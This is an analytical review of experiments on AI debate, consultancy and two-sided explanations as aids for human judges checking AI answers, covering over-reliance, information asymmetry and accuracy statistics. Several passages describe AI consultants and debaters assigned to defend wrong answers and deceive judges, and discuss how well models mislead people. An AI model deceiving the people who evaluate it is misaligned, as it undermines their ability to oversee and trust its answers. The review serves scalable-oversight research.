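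The full write-up raised accuracy by about 15 points on sentences the AI got right and lowered it by about 16 points, to slightly worse than a coin toss, on sentences the AI got wrong. That loss was highly significant and is a clear sign of over-reliance. Because the AI was right somewhat more often than not, average accuracy still rose by 2.5 points, so the average alone makes the write-up look harmless and nearly ineffective.

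Debate had no significant effect, whether the AI was right or wrong. In both cases the estimates are two or three points below the unaided baseline. By the same arithmetic, judges agreed with the AI's verdict on roughly 58% of the sentences after reading a debate, the same rate as when they had no help and never saw the verdict. After reading the full write-up, they agreed with it about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues suggested that people who saw the debate may have ignored it.

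They described the debate result as low over-reliance and high under-reliance. The term "under-reliance" fits debate awkwardly. "The AI's verdict" here means the one that most of its runs had reached, and the debate display did not tell judges which one that was, so they could hardly have trusted it too little. The experiment shows that judges did not pick the better-supported side more often than they would have without reading either write-up.

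Under-reliance on the AI was common in every group, as no kind of help brought judges close to 100% accuracy on the sentences that the AI had got right. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) also ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people give AI predictions too little weight, partly because they overestimate how precise their own information is. However, some distrust was sensible on the 280 sentences, because the judges were more accurate than the AI and could not know which of its verdicts were correct.

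### Quotations with and without the arguments

Judges who saw the debate were 8.4 points less accurate than the most successful group, although they saw everything that group saw. The write-up for the majority verdict contained the same search results and quotations, and the debate added the AI's reasoning, its verdict and a second write-up. Parrish and colleagues had found the same pattern with stories, but their judges' accuracy fell by only two or three points.

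The DeepMind comparison isolates the effect of the arguments less well than the New York University one, where judges in the evidence-only condition saw the quotations that both writers had picked. At DeepMind, the evidence-only group saw quotations from one write-up, and no group saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. The extra quotations in the debate could have caused some of the harm, because for three in five sentences they came from a run that had reached the wrong verdict. The debate's length could also have contributed, since it had twice as much text as the next longest display.

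Two other experiments from 2026 also suggest that people use source material well when they check facts. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on claims from professional fact-checking sites. Everyone saw the verdict and how certain the AI was, and could click to open two source documents. Some people also saw an explanation of either the verdict or the AI's uncertainty. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they saw an explanation. This finding doesn't show how much the documents improved their decisions.

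In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people checked AI answers using either the full document or three passages picked by a standard search algorithm, which did not select them to support either side. People with the passages were faster than those with the full document and about as accurate.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that summarises the work by Warren and colleagues, reports that explanations did not increase over-reliance, whereas the full write-up in DeepMind's experiment increased it sharply. The comparison groups probably account for much of the difference. Everyone in the study by Warren and colleagues saw the AI's verdict, so any influence it had also affected the group without explanations. DeepMind's unaided judges saw no verdict. Warren and colleagues also gave everyone the source documents, and some participants said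 they had used them to catch persuasive but misleading explanations.

### Practice and pay

Even the benefit of the quotations did not last. Jain and colleagues later ran more experiments with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice at this task and similar ones. On the 280 sentences, unaided judges now scored 74.1%, up from 67.3% and slightly above the 73.3% scored by the best of the ten earlier groups, which had seen the AI's quotations. Some of the rise may reflect which workers came back rather than what they had learned. Either way, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and the full write-up with the AI's confidence now measurably lowered accuracy, to 70.0%.

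Practice may also have contributed to the paper's best result, as Jain and colleagues acknowledged. Between the two waves, the researchers showed search results and quotations to 264 people and took a majority vote on each of the 280 sentences. These votes, combined with the AI's verdicts on the rest of the set, gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, two percentage points higher than the same system had achieved with unaided people in the first wave. But workers from all the earlier experiments could take part, so many of the 264 may have had more practice than the unaided group. In the later wave, when both groups included practised workers, the system reached 90.5% with quotations and 90.3% without them.

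Bonuses for accuracy made less difference than practice. In further experiments, the researchers doubled the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their sentences right. With this bonus on offer, unaided judges scored 68.9% on the 280 sentences and judges with the quotations scored 72.4%, a gap that was no longer statistically significant. The bonus also didn't stop people from over-relying on the full write-up.

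The researchers tested debate only with relatively inexperienced judges on ordinary pay, not in the bonus experiments or the later wave. These judges arguably had the most to gain from help, so there is little reason to expect that debate would have done better with practised judges.

### Two suggested answers to harder questions

Rishub Jain, one of the two lead researchers at DeepMind, later directed a project that tried a related format on a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation, but only for questions on which the model had low confidence. The questions covered expert knowledge, long texts, facts that people had to search for, and conversations in which an AI might be acting deceptively.

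This time people's accuracy rose, from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with the two suggestions, just above the 37.7% that the model scored alone. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's top answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, and only the first increase was statistically significant. Weighted by how often the model was right or wrong, these increases add up to the overall gain (0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 = 9.9 points). Two-thirds of that gain came from people accepting the model's top answer when it was right. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

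The contrast with DeepMind's debate is probably due to the number of possible answers. Many of Xu and colleagues' questions were open-ended or had up to eleven options, so people learned a great deal from seeing two likely answers, before reading either explanation. A judge deciding whether a sentence is accurate already knows both possible verdicts, so any benefit has to come from the arguments and evidence themselves.

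The 20 questions closest to DeepMind's task were ones people could answer by searching for facts. On these, individual accuracy rose from 31.7% to 36.7% with the two suggestions, while the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 45% to 30%. With so few questions, neither change is strong evidence of an effect.

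## Does showing both sides stop people from trusting wrong answers?

In DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, the debate did not make people over-rely on the AI, but it did not help them either. Two other experiments had more encouraging results with contrastive explanations, which show the case for and against a claim or answer side by side. But these explanations can reduce over-reliance simply by making people doubt all answers, including correct ones.

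### ChatGPT argues both sides of a claim

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people on Prolific to decide whether claims were true or false. The claims came from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of statements that crowdworkers had based on Wikipedia and worded to fool other people. The researchers sampled 200 claims, half true and half false, that each took at least two Wikipedia sentences to check. Each person judged 20 claims and was told not to search for them online. The five groups had 16 people each, so each group made 320 judgments.

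One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs retrieved by a search system for each claim. A third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which had received the same paragraphs and said whether the claim was true. A fourth saw both the paragraphs and that explanation. The last group saw two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one prompted by asking why the claim was true and the other by asking why it was false. Si and colleagues likened this display to single-turn debate.

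The one-sided explanation reached the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The last two columns of the table show how people in every group did on the claims it got right and on those it got wrong:

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Explanation right | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
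| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |

The two figures marked "about" are estimates, calculated by averaging the last two columns with weights of 78% and 22%. In the other rows, this method gives results within two points of the published figures.

When ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was wrong, people who read it were right only 35% of the time, much worse than chance. Showing both sides raised their accuracy to 56% (p = 0.009). But when ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was correct, showing both sides lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% (p = 0.008), because people could no longer simply accept its verdict.

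Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of claims it gets right, switching from one side to both changes accuracy by −14p + 21(1 − p) points, which is zero when p is 0.6. If the AI is right more than 60% of the time, people would do better with the one-sided explanation. At ChatGPT's 78%, showing both sides lowered accuracy by about six points. The break-even point will vary between tasks, and it would be higher where accepting a false claim does more harm than rejecting a true one.

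People who saw both sides were slightly more accurate than people who saw the Wikipedia paragraphs when the one-sided explanation was wrong (56% against 54%), but less accurate when it was right (73% against 79%). Si and colleagues concluded that the two-sided display did not significantly beat the paragraphs. It did beat showing the claim alone by about ten points. They did not report a test of that gain, but individual scores within the groups typically varied by about 12 points, which implies a standard error of around four points, so the gain is probably real.

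The ten-point gain over the unaided baseline is larger than single-turn debate achieved at New York University or DeepMind, probably because the people in this experiment had no other source of information. Only ChatGPT had the Wikipedia paragraphs, so even an explanation for the wrong side could contain facts that were new to them. The judges in the other two experiments could search the story or the web.

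ChatGPT was also bad at defending false positions. It argued against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by writing that Neptune has 14 known moons and concluding that this contradicted the claim. When people described how they had decided, 42% of the reasons were about which case seemed stronger, and 27% were that both explanations supported the same answer. For instance, one false claim was about "the only verified original sled prop" from *Citizen Kane*, and ChatGPT wrote in both explanations that there was more than one sled. A more capable model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so readers would lose a useful clue.

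Another false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The explanation in favour repeated the claim and attributed it to Wikipedia, while the explanation against gave the correct rank, fifth. A reader can't tell from the two texts alone which number is right, but could quickly find out by checking the source.

### Exam answers that were wrong half the time

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati reported a more favourable result in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but could not easily check the answer, so they gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged whether eight answers by the AI model DeepSeek R1 were correct, of which four were right and four wrong. Four of the eight problems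 were the same for everyone.

There were five groups of 25 people. All of them saw R1's answer, and four groups also saw some form of explanation:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Cases for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
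| R1's full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |

The accuracy figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 53.8% for the answer alone and 60.4% for the reasoning trace, but only the appendix figures are consistent with the acceptance rates.

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, and they were about seven points more accurate than people who saw only the answer. By Palod and colleagues' own figures, however, people who read the reasoning trace told right answers from wrong ones about as well, although the paper concluded that only showing both sides genuinely helped them do this. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, accuracy depends on the gap between the acceptance rates for each, which was 20.8 points with both sides and 21 points with the trace. People who read the trace accepted more answers of both kinds.

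The evidence that judges do better with both sides than with the answer alone is also fairly weak. The published percentages imply 192 judgments in each of these two groups, slightly fewer than the planned 200, so the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about five points. The paper's 95% interval for the gain runs from −2.6 to +17.0 points. Only half of the judgments concerned wrong answers, so the standard error for those is about seven points, about as large as the fall in acceptance from 54.2% to 46.9%.

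Palod and colleagues tested for significance using a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems. Compared with seeing the answer alone, seeing both sides significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.032), but the fall in acceptance of wrong answers was not significant (p = 0.156). People accepted wrong answers significantly less often with both sides than with only a case for the answer (p = 0.017). The accuracy gain would not remain significant after a strict correction for the four comparisons the researchers made on accuracy. Its confidence interval is also narrower than the raw counts would give, which is odd because allowing for differences between people usually widens such an interval.

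The effect of seeing both sides may also have depended on how familiar people were with the problem. Before seeing R1's answer, people said whether they knew the solution, might find it given time, or could not solve the problem. On problems they thought they might solve, accuracy was 64.0% with both sides and 47.4% with the answer alone. On problems they said they could not solve, it was 56.7% with both sides and 46.7% with the answer alone. But on problems they said they already knew how to solve, accuracy was lower with both sides (61.5%) than with the answer alone (80.0%).

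These results are weak evidence that two-sided explanations help uncertain people and confuse knowledgeable ones. The 61.5% appears to come from only 13 judgments, a count inferred from the published percentages. The gains on unfamiliar problems rest on more data, but part of them may be due to an unlucky comparison group, since people who saw only the answer did slightly worse than chance on those problems.

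### How these displays differ from a debate

Neither experiment had models compete to win a debate. Si and colleagues prompted one model separately for each side, so neither explanation responded to the other, as in single-turn simultaneous debate. Palod and colleagues used a single prompt to ask DeepSeek V3 for the cases for and against R1's answer, each up to 250 words long. For the case against, V3 had to explain why the answer might be wrong but did not have to defend a different one.

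In the published example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The case for its answer works through the calculation. The case against lists possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign or a missing factor of one half, without showing that R1 made any of them. A reader might learn something from how vague these objections are, but a debater rewarded for winning would have every reason to make them sound specific.

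R1's answer also stayed on the screen, whereas a debate judge has no single AI answer to follow. People who see an AI's answer can rely on it too much, and a case against it can make them reconsider. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people who saw a model's suggested answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. People who worked on parts of a question without seeing the suggested answers did not show the same imbalance between right and wrong answers.

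In Si and colleagues' study, the group shown both sides saw no overall verdict. On the claims that ChatGPT had explained wrongly, accuracy was 35% with the one-sided explanation, 49% with no explanation and 56% with both sides. Two-thirds of the improvement from one side to both could therefore have come from removing the misleading explanation.

Different baselines explain much of the apparent conflict with the earlier experiments. Palod and colleagues compared showing both sides with showing only the answer, and had no group that saw independent evidence, such as a textbook passage on the method. Si and colleagues had such a group, and people who saw both sides did better than those who saw only the claim, but no better than those who saw the evidence. The first New York University study had the same pattern.

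### When a second AI really disagrees

People learn little from an argument against an answer if the system produces one every time. Disagreement is more informative when two models have each made their own prediction, because it suggests that the case is difficult. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, tested whether people respond to this difference. They asked 178 people to spot fake hotel reviews, with help from a model that highlighted the words behind its prediction. Everyone saw the same 20 reviews, chosen because a second model disagreed with the first. The first model was wrong on eight of them.

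People who also saw the second model's prediction and highlighted words followed the first model's mistakes significantly less often than people who saw only the first model's explanation. They also followed those mistakes less often than a group that saw evidence for and against from the first model alone (p = 0.009). Since that group also saw both sides, it seems to have mattered which model the objection came from.

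However, accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. If accuracy stayed the same, people rejected one more of the model's correct predictions for every extra mistake they rejected. A separate group without AI help scored 61%, which was not significantly different either. People who saw the second model's dissent agreed with the first model about as often as this unaided group, which never saw the first model's predictions. One participant described consulting the AI briefly and then going "with my own determination". Jain and colleagues suspected that the judges who saw their debate did something similar.

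Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found a similar trade-off with panels of AI advisers. They had 348 people predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. People made a prediction, read advice and explanations from one, three or five models, then gave a final answer. Each model was right 70% of the time.

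On the income task with three advisers, people who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, but 60% of the time when one of them dissented. A dissenter also made people less likely to correct their mistakes. People who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time when all three advisers were right, but only 46% of the time when one dissented. The other two tasks showed the same pattern less strongly. Some of the difference may come from the cases themselves, since the researchers did not choose when the models would disagree.

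Of these conditions, a panel of five that splits three to two is the closest to a debate. Advice from these panels did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any of the three tasks, whereas advice from panels that split four to one improved it on all three. Tsuchiya and Baba suggested that a nearly even split confused people.

Two other papers suggest the same. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes teams of people answering questions with two AI agents. When the agents agreed, under-reliance fell substantially, and teams that switched to the agents' shared answer were highly accurate. A debate with assigned sides can't give people that signal, because the two sides disagree on every question, easy or hard. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, varied how finely an AI's advice was broken up and whether its parts agreed. This changed how often people followed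 the AI, but not how well they told its good advice from its bad.

### Raising doubts only when people are too trusting

In practice, people usually know that an AI is right more often than not, and that may make them too ready to accept its answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues told 192 people that a model was correct most of the time, then let them question it about problems outside their expertise. The model, a version of GPT-4, was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the people first read its arguments for both possible answers.

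Reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, but the study found no overall advantage. Accuracy on the other questions didn't necessarily fall. Only a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, so even a 12-point gain on those would raise overall accuracy by just three points, which would be easy to miss in a study of this size.

A more selective approach is to show the case against the AI's answer only to people who seem too trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with members of the public answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. After every problem, people learned the correct answer and rated their trust in a simulated AI assistant from 0 to 10. One group saw one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong only when their last rating was above 8. A second group always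 saw such reasons, and a third never did.

The selective group did best. When trust was high and the person's first answer differed from the AI's, over-reliance was 10–23% lower than without counter-arguments, and final decisions were 8–20% more accurate. Always showing the counter-arguments helped less. When trust was high and the AI overstated its confidence, people who always saw counter-arguments did worse than people who never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suspected that when counter-arguments appear every time, as they would in a debate, people stop examining them closely.

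This method would be hard to use outside an experiment because people rarely find out straight away whether a decision was right, and the researchers could not reliably infer trust from behaviour alone. The content of the counter-argument may also not be essential. In a further test on the science questions, the researchers showed no counter-argument and made highly trusting people wait ten seconds before answering, which also reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

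## Why did other debate experiments find gains for human judges?

Between 2023 and 2026, three teams reported better results from debates with several turns than from a single adviser. Their debaters could answer each other, which the single-turn format rules out, but the replies may not fully explain the gains. The judges could not look anything up, so most of what they learned came from the debaters. The teams also usually compared debate with consultancy, in which the researchers make the adviser defend a wrong answer half the time.

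### A story that only the debaters could read

In 2023, Michael and colleagues used the QuALITY stories again, but this time the judges couldn't read them. Judges saw only the question, the two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and any short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Researchers call it information asymmetry when debaters can see material, such as a source text, that the judge cannot.

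Nineteen people took turns debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. The two debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously, as in the single-turn format. They then spoke in turn and could answer each other. The judge could ask questions between rounds and decided when to stop. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average, and by the end the debaters had revealed about 3.5% of the story.

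For comparison, judges questioned a consultant, who had twice as much space per turn. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

Because the stories were fiction, judges started with almost no information about which answer was right. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so the unaided baseline was close to 50%. Debate raised accuracy by about 34 points, and even consultancy raised it by about 24. People who know nothing about a story can learn a lot from somebody who has read it, even if that person has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. In the single-turn study of 2022, judges who could search the story for 90 seconds already scored close to 70% without reading any arguments.

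### How large was the effect?

When the paper appeared, some readers objected that debate's ten-point lead over consultancy was small and only just significant. I think the objection is fair. The counts imply a 95% interval from about zero to 21 points if the sessions were independent, but the same 19 people judged all of them. The researchers also didn't randomly assign sessions to the two formats. They began collecting debates in February 2023 and introduced consultancy only in June, and some of the participants changed in between.

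The judges' scores make the benefit look smaller still. At the end of a session, each judge gave a probability *p* to the answer that turned out to be correct, and received

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

where *t* is the number of times the judge had asked for another round. This rule punishes confident mistakes heavily and charges a little for time. A judge who called the question fifty-fifty and stopped at once would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 after human debates and −1.24 after human consultancies. By this measure, debate was only slightly better than giving up immediately, and consultancy was worse.

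Some of the mistakes look avoidable. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates that ended in a wrong verdict and found that the honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46% of them. In 25%, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply. Stopping early may not have caused those mistakes, since judges may also have stopped early in many debates they got right. In the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the most common problem was that the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

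Debate had no such lead over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Human judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated material the debaters had already used, compared with 3% in human debates. Judges also rated GPT-4 worse than people at responding to its opponent.

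GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, which made them more accurate in consultancy. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debate therefore had an advantage over consultancy only when the advisers were good at deceiving people. This is weak evidence about current models, which argue much better than the GPT-4 of 2023.

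### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues tested debate on people who already had opinions. They surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges. Half had mainstream views, and the rest were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had already checked against scientific papers. One was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. The debate lasted three rounds, and the judge could question either debater. The debaters could cite web pages from a pool that contained both reliable sources and misinformation. The judges could not open these sources, so they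 had to rely on what the debaters told them about the evidence.

After removing incomplete and rushed sessions, the researchers had 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Judges answered before and after each one:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
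| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised both groups about seven points above their first answers. However, no group spent the same amount of time, about eleven minutes, reading the sources or thinking again instead.

Sceptics were 4.7 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.2). The gap was 15.2 points among mainstream judges, but the researchers did not find a significant effect of judges' views on how much the format mattered (p = 0.13).

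The order of the sessions also favoured debate. All 68 judges took part in the consultancies first. Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were more practised and more careful than the consultancy judges. Their first answers were only about two points more accurate, so they didn't know much more about COVID-19, but careful people may get more out of any discussion. Some of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy may have come from this selection.

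### Unfamiliar science and technology

Carro and colleagues used a much newer model in October 2026 and gave the debaters no source text. They recruited 507 people across five conditions. One group questioned a consultant. Another read a debate and answered the question being debated. A third read a debate and answered a different question on the same topic. People in the last two groups read a debate, answered, and then discussed it with other people or with two AI models.

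The questions covered ten subjects, including mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question over three turns of up to 100 words each. The human judges each read one debate, could not question the debaters, and were told not to look anything up.

One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The correct statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then gave up. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde, a British-French supersonic airliner, began commercial service in 1976. The other debater insisted that there was nothing to ban because nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably carry passengers at such speeds. Anyone who remembers Concorde would know to distrust that claim. The researchers made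 every debater defend a general position like this one as well as the specific statement, which may have made some of the false arguments easier to see through.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the question it was about (p = 0.028). It did not change significantly among the 80 who questioned a consultant (51.3% to 48.8%).

The debate group's starting accuracy was below 50% because of judges who held a false belief about the topic. Only 20% of these judges chose the correct statement at first, and 44.4% did after the debate. Anything that made them doubt themselves would have moved their accuracy towards 50%. But doubt would also have lowered the accuracy of the judges who started with a true belief, and theirs rose from 61.7% to 70.2%, although that rise was not significant on its own. After the debate, 53 of the 92 judges were right, which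 is not significantly better than chance.

A significant improvement in one group but not in another does not show that the two groups differ. Carro and colleagues did not report a direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges, but one can be calculated from their figures. After the session, 53 of 92 debate judges were right, compared with 39 of 80 consultancy judges. The difference of 8.9 percentage points (95% interval about −6 to +24) could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.25).

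The groups differ more clearly in how their accuracy changed. It rose 16.3 points with debate and fell 2.5 points with consultancy, and the interval for this gap is about 2 to 36 points. But the comparison favors debate, because the debate group started ten points lower and so had more mistakes to correct. Among people with a false belief, 37.5% of the consultancy group had chosen the correct statement before the session, nearly twice the share in the debate group.

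The two discussion groups provide stronger evidence that people learned from the debates. Their members also read a debate and answered before any discussion began. Adding them to the 92 gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight switched to the correct statement and 25 switched away from it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Because this larger group started close to 50%, a low starting point cannot explain the gain. However, its final accuracy was ten points higher than the small consultancy group's, and that difference is not statistically significant.

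Discussing the debate afterwards, with each other or with AI models, did not significantly improve people's accuracy. Majority voting looked more promising. When the researchers put judges of the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it.

### Fewer people misled, but no more mistakes corrected

The published counts from the experiment by Carro and colleagues also show that debate's lead over consultancy came from people who were right at the start. Only 4 of 38 abandoned the correct answer after a debate (11%), compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy (44%). Among people who started with the wrong answer, 19 of 54 switched to the correct one after a debate (35%), and 16 of 39 did so after a consultancy (41%).

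Mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment behaved similarly. They switched from a wrong answer to the right one in about 15% of sessions in both formats, but switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. Sceptical judges showed no significant difference between formats in either direction.

In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the consultant was wrong. If *q* is the share of claims on which the consultant is right, judges' final accuracy is roughly

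accuracy = 84*q* + 37(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.5 this gives about 60%, which matches what the researchers found. It reaches debate's 70% when *q* is about 0.7. So an adviser that was right more than 70% of the time would have helped judges more than the debates did, if judges responded to it in the same way. They might trust such an adviser more, though, which would help them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

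*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy has the same structure as ordinary use of an AI system, in which one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But ordinary users don't usually face a model told to defend the wrong answer half the time. The experiments show that debate protects people from such a model, but not that it would beat a model meant to answer correctly.

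In their 2024 experiments, which used AI models as judges, Kenton and colleagues included such an adviser. They separately analysed the consultancies in which the consultant defended the answer it would have given itself. On questions about an article that the judge could not see, this answer was right 88% of the time, and judges were more accurate with consultancy than with a debate in which one side defended the same answer. On text questions without an article, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate.

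Debate still had one clear advantage in that judges noticed the model's wrong answers far more often when a second debater had argued against them. But with a second debater, judges also accepted the model's correct answers somewhat less often. Si and colleagues found the same trade-off when they showed people contrastive explanations.

### What happens when the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues also tested the effect of hiding the source from the judge. On three of their nine tasks, the debaters could read an article and the judge could not. Debate made every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest model, more accurate than it was when answering alone without the article. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, was most accurate when given the article without any debate.

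So debate recovered part of what the judge had lost by not seeing the article. When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate did not reliably beat having them answer alone, even though the debaters were stronger models than most of the judges and might have helped by reasoning better.

Carro and colleagues found something similar when they gave their debates to AI judges. Five commercial models chose the correct statement at least 84% of the time before reading anything, probably because the facts were in their training data. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after the debates, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop was not quite significant. People, who knew much less about the subjects, gained from the same debates. The researchers suggested this was because debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when it has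 to change an existing belief. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that debate helps AI judges only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People without access to a source can gain from opposing arguments even when the two sides never reply to each other. Si and colleagues' participants gained from two separate ChatGPT explanations. This suggests that the judges' lack of information may explain much of why some experiments found gains and others did not.

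If so, the arguments may matter less than the facts they contain. Kenton and colleagues noted that verified quotations alone helped judges more than quotations and arguments together in an earlier QuALITY experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024). None of the three human experiments with several turns included a group that saw only the evidence. Michael and colleagues' judges might have done as well with just the debaters' quotations, and the COVID-19 judges might have done better if they could have read the sources.

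### Differences that the experiments cannot separate

The table sets the two main single-turn experiments beside the later ones. An arrow shows the same judges before and after the session.

| Experiment | Turns per debater | Who could see the source | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, human debaters | 1 | Debaters, and judges for 90 seconds | Story with quotations | Debate two or three points lower |
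| Jain and colleagues, AI write-ups | 1 | Both, as judges could search the web | No help | Debate 64.9%, no help 67.3% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 2.7 on average | Debaters only | Consultancy | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | 3.8 on average | Debaters only | Consultancy | Debate 78%, consultancy 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues, AI debaters | 3 | Debaters only | First answers and consultancy | Debate 63.2% → 70.1%, consultancy 61.4% → 60.0% |
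| Carro and colleagues, AI debaters | 3 | No source text, and judges could not look things up | First answers and consultancy | Debate 41.3% → 57.6%, consultancy 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Kenton and colleagues, AI judges, hidden article | 3 | Debaters only | Answering with and without the article | Debate usually better than no article, always worse than reading it |
| Kenton and colleagues, AI judges, no article | 3 | Nothing hidden | Answering alone | Mixed, with little or no gain |

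Unlike the single-turn studies, the three later experiments with human judges kept the judge from seeing the source or checking the facts, and gave the debaters more turns and a chance to reply. None of them tested these changes separately, so their results cannot show how much the replies contributed.

Michael and colleagues thought that hiding the story had helped, but they also gave other reasons why they found a gain and the 2022 studies did not. Their debaters never knew whether a round would be the last. Any false claim might be challenged in the next round, so they always had a reason not to lie. The judges could also ask questions, which may have drawn out more useful evidence.

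The later experiments suggest that some of these factors are not essential. The people who read Carro and colleagues' debates could not ask questions, but their accuracy still rose. Skilled human debaters are not essential either, since AI models wrote the debates in that experiment and in the one on COVID-19. But neither experiment included a single-turn version, so the gains could still have depended on the debaters' replies to each other.

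Among these studies, only Kenton and colleagues compared debate lengths directly. Their AI judges did not do significantly better with three rounds than with one, even on the tasks with a hidden article. That favours the hidden article as the explanation for the gains, but people may use replies better than those models did. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument.

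An experiment could separate the two explanations by hiding the story from all the human judges and giving some of them one round of debate and others several. A third group that saw only the debaters' quotations would show whether the arguments helped judges more than the quotations alone.

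## Was there too much to read, or did the two arguments cancel out?

Judges who could look at the source gained nothing from also reading two opposing arguments. Jain and colleagues suggested that the debate might have been too long. It had twice as much text as the next longest display, which they thought "could have easily led to raters disengaging and ignoring the assistance."

Even judges who read both arguments carefully may learn little, because both seem equally convincing or because they trust neither side. Shorter arguments would help a judge who has too much to read, but not one who finds both sides equally convincing.

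### Did the judges stop reading?

Information overload occurs when judges make worse decisions because they have more material than they can or will process. If overload explains why debate failed, judges should do better with shorter arguments or more time, and those who give up on the text should perform about as well as they would without help.

DeepMind's accuracy figures fit that last prediction, since the debate had no significant effect whether the AI was right or wrong. The time people spent is harder to interpret. Every group that received help spent longer on each sentence than people without help, so those who saw the debate did not simply skip it. But the slowest group saw only the search results. The debate included two sets of search results and much more, so people probably read only part of it. In the sample write-up, the search results stay hidden until the judge clicks on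 them, which makes them easy to skip.

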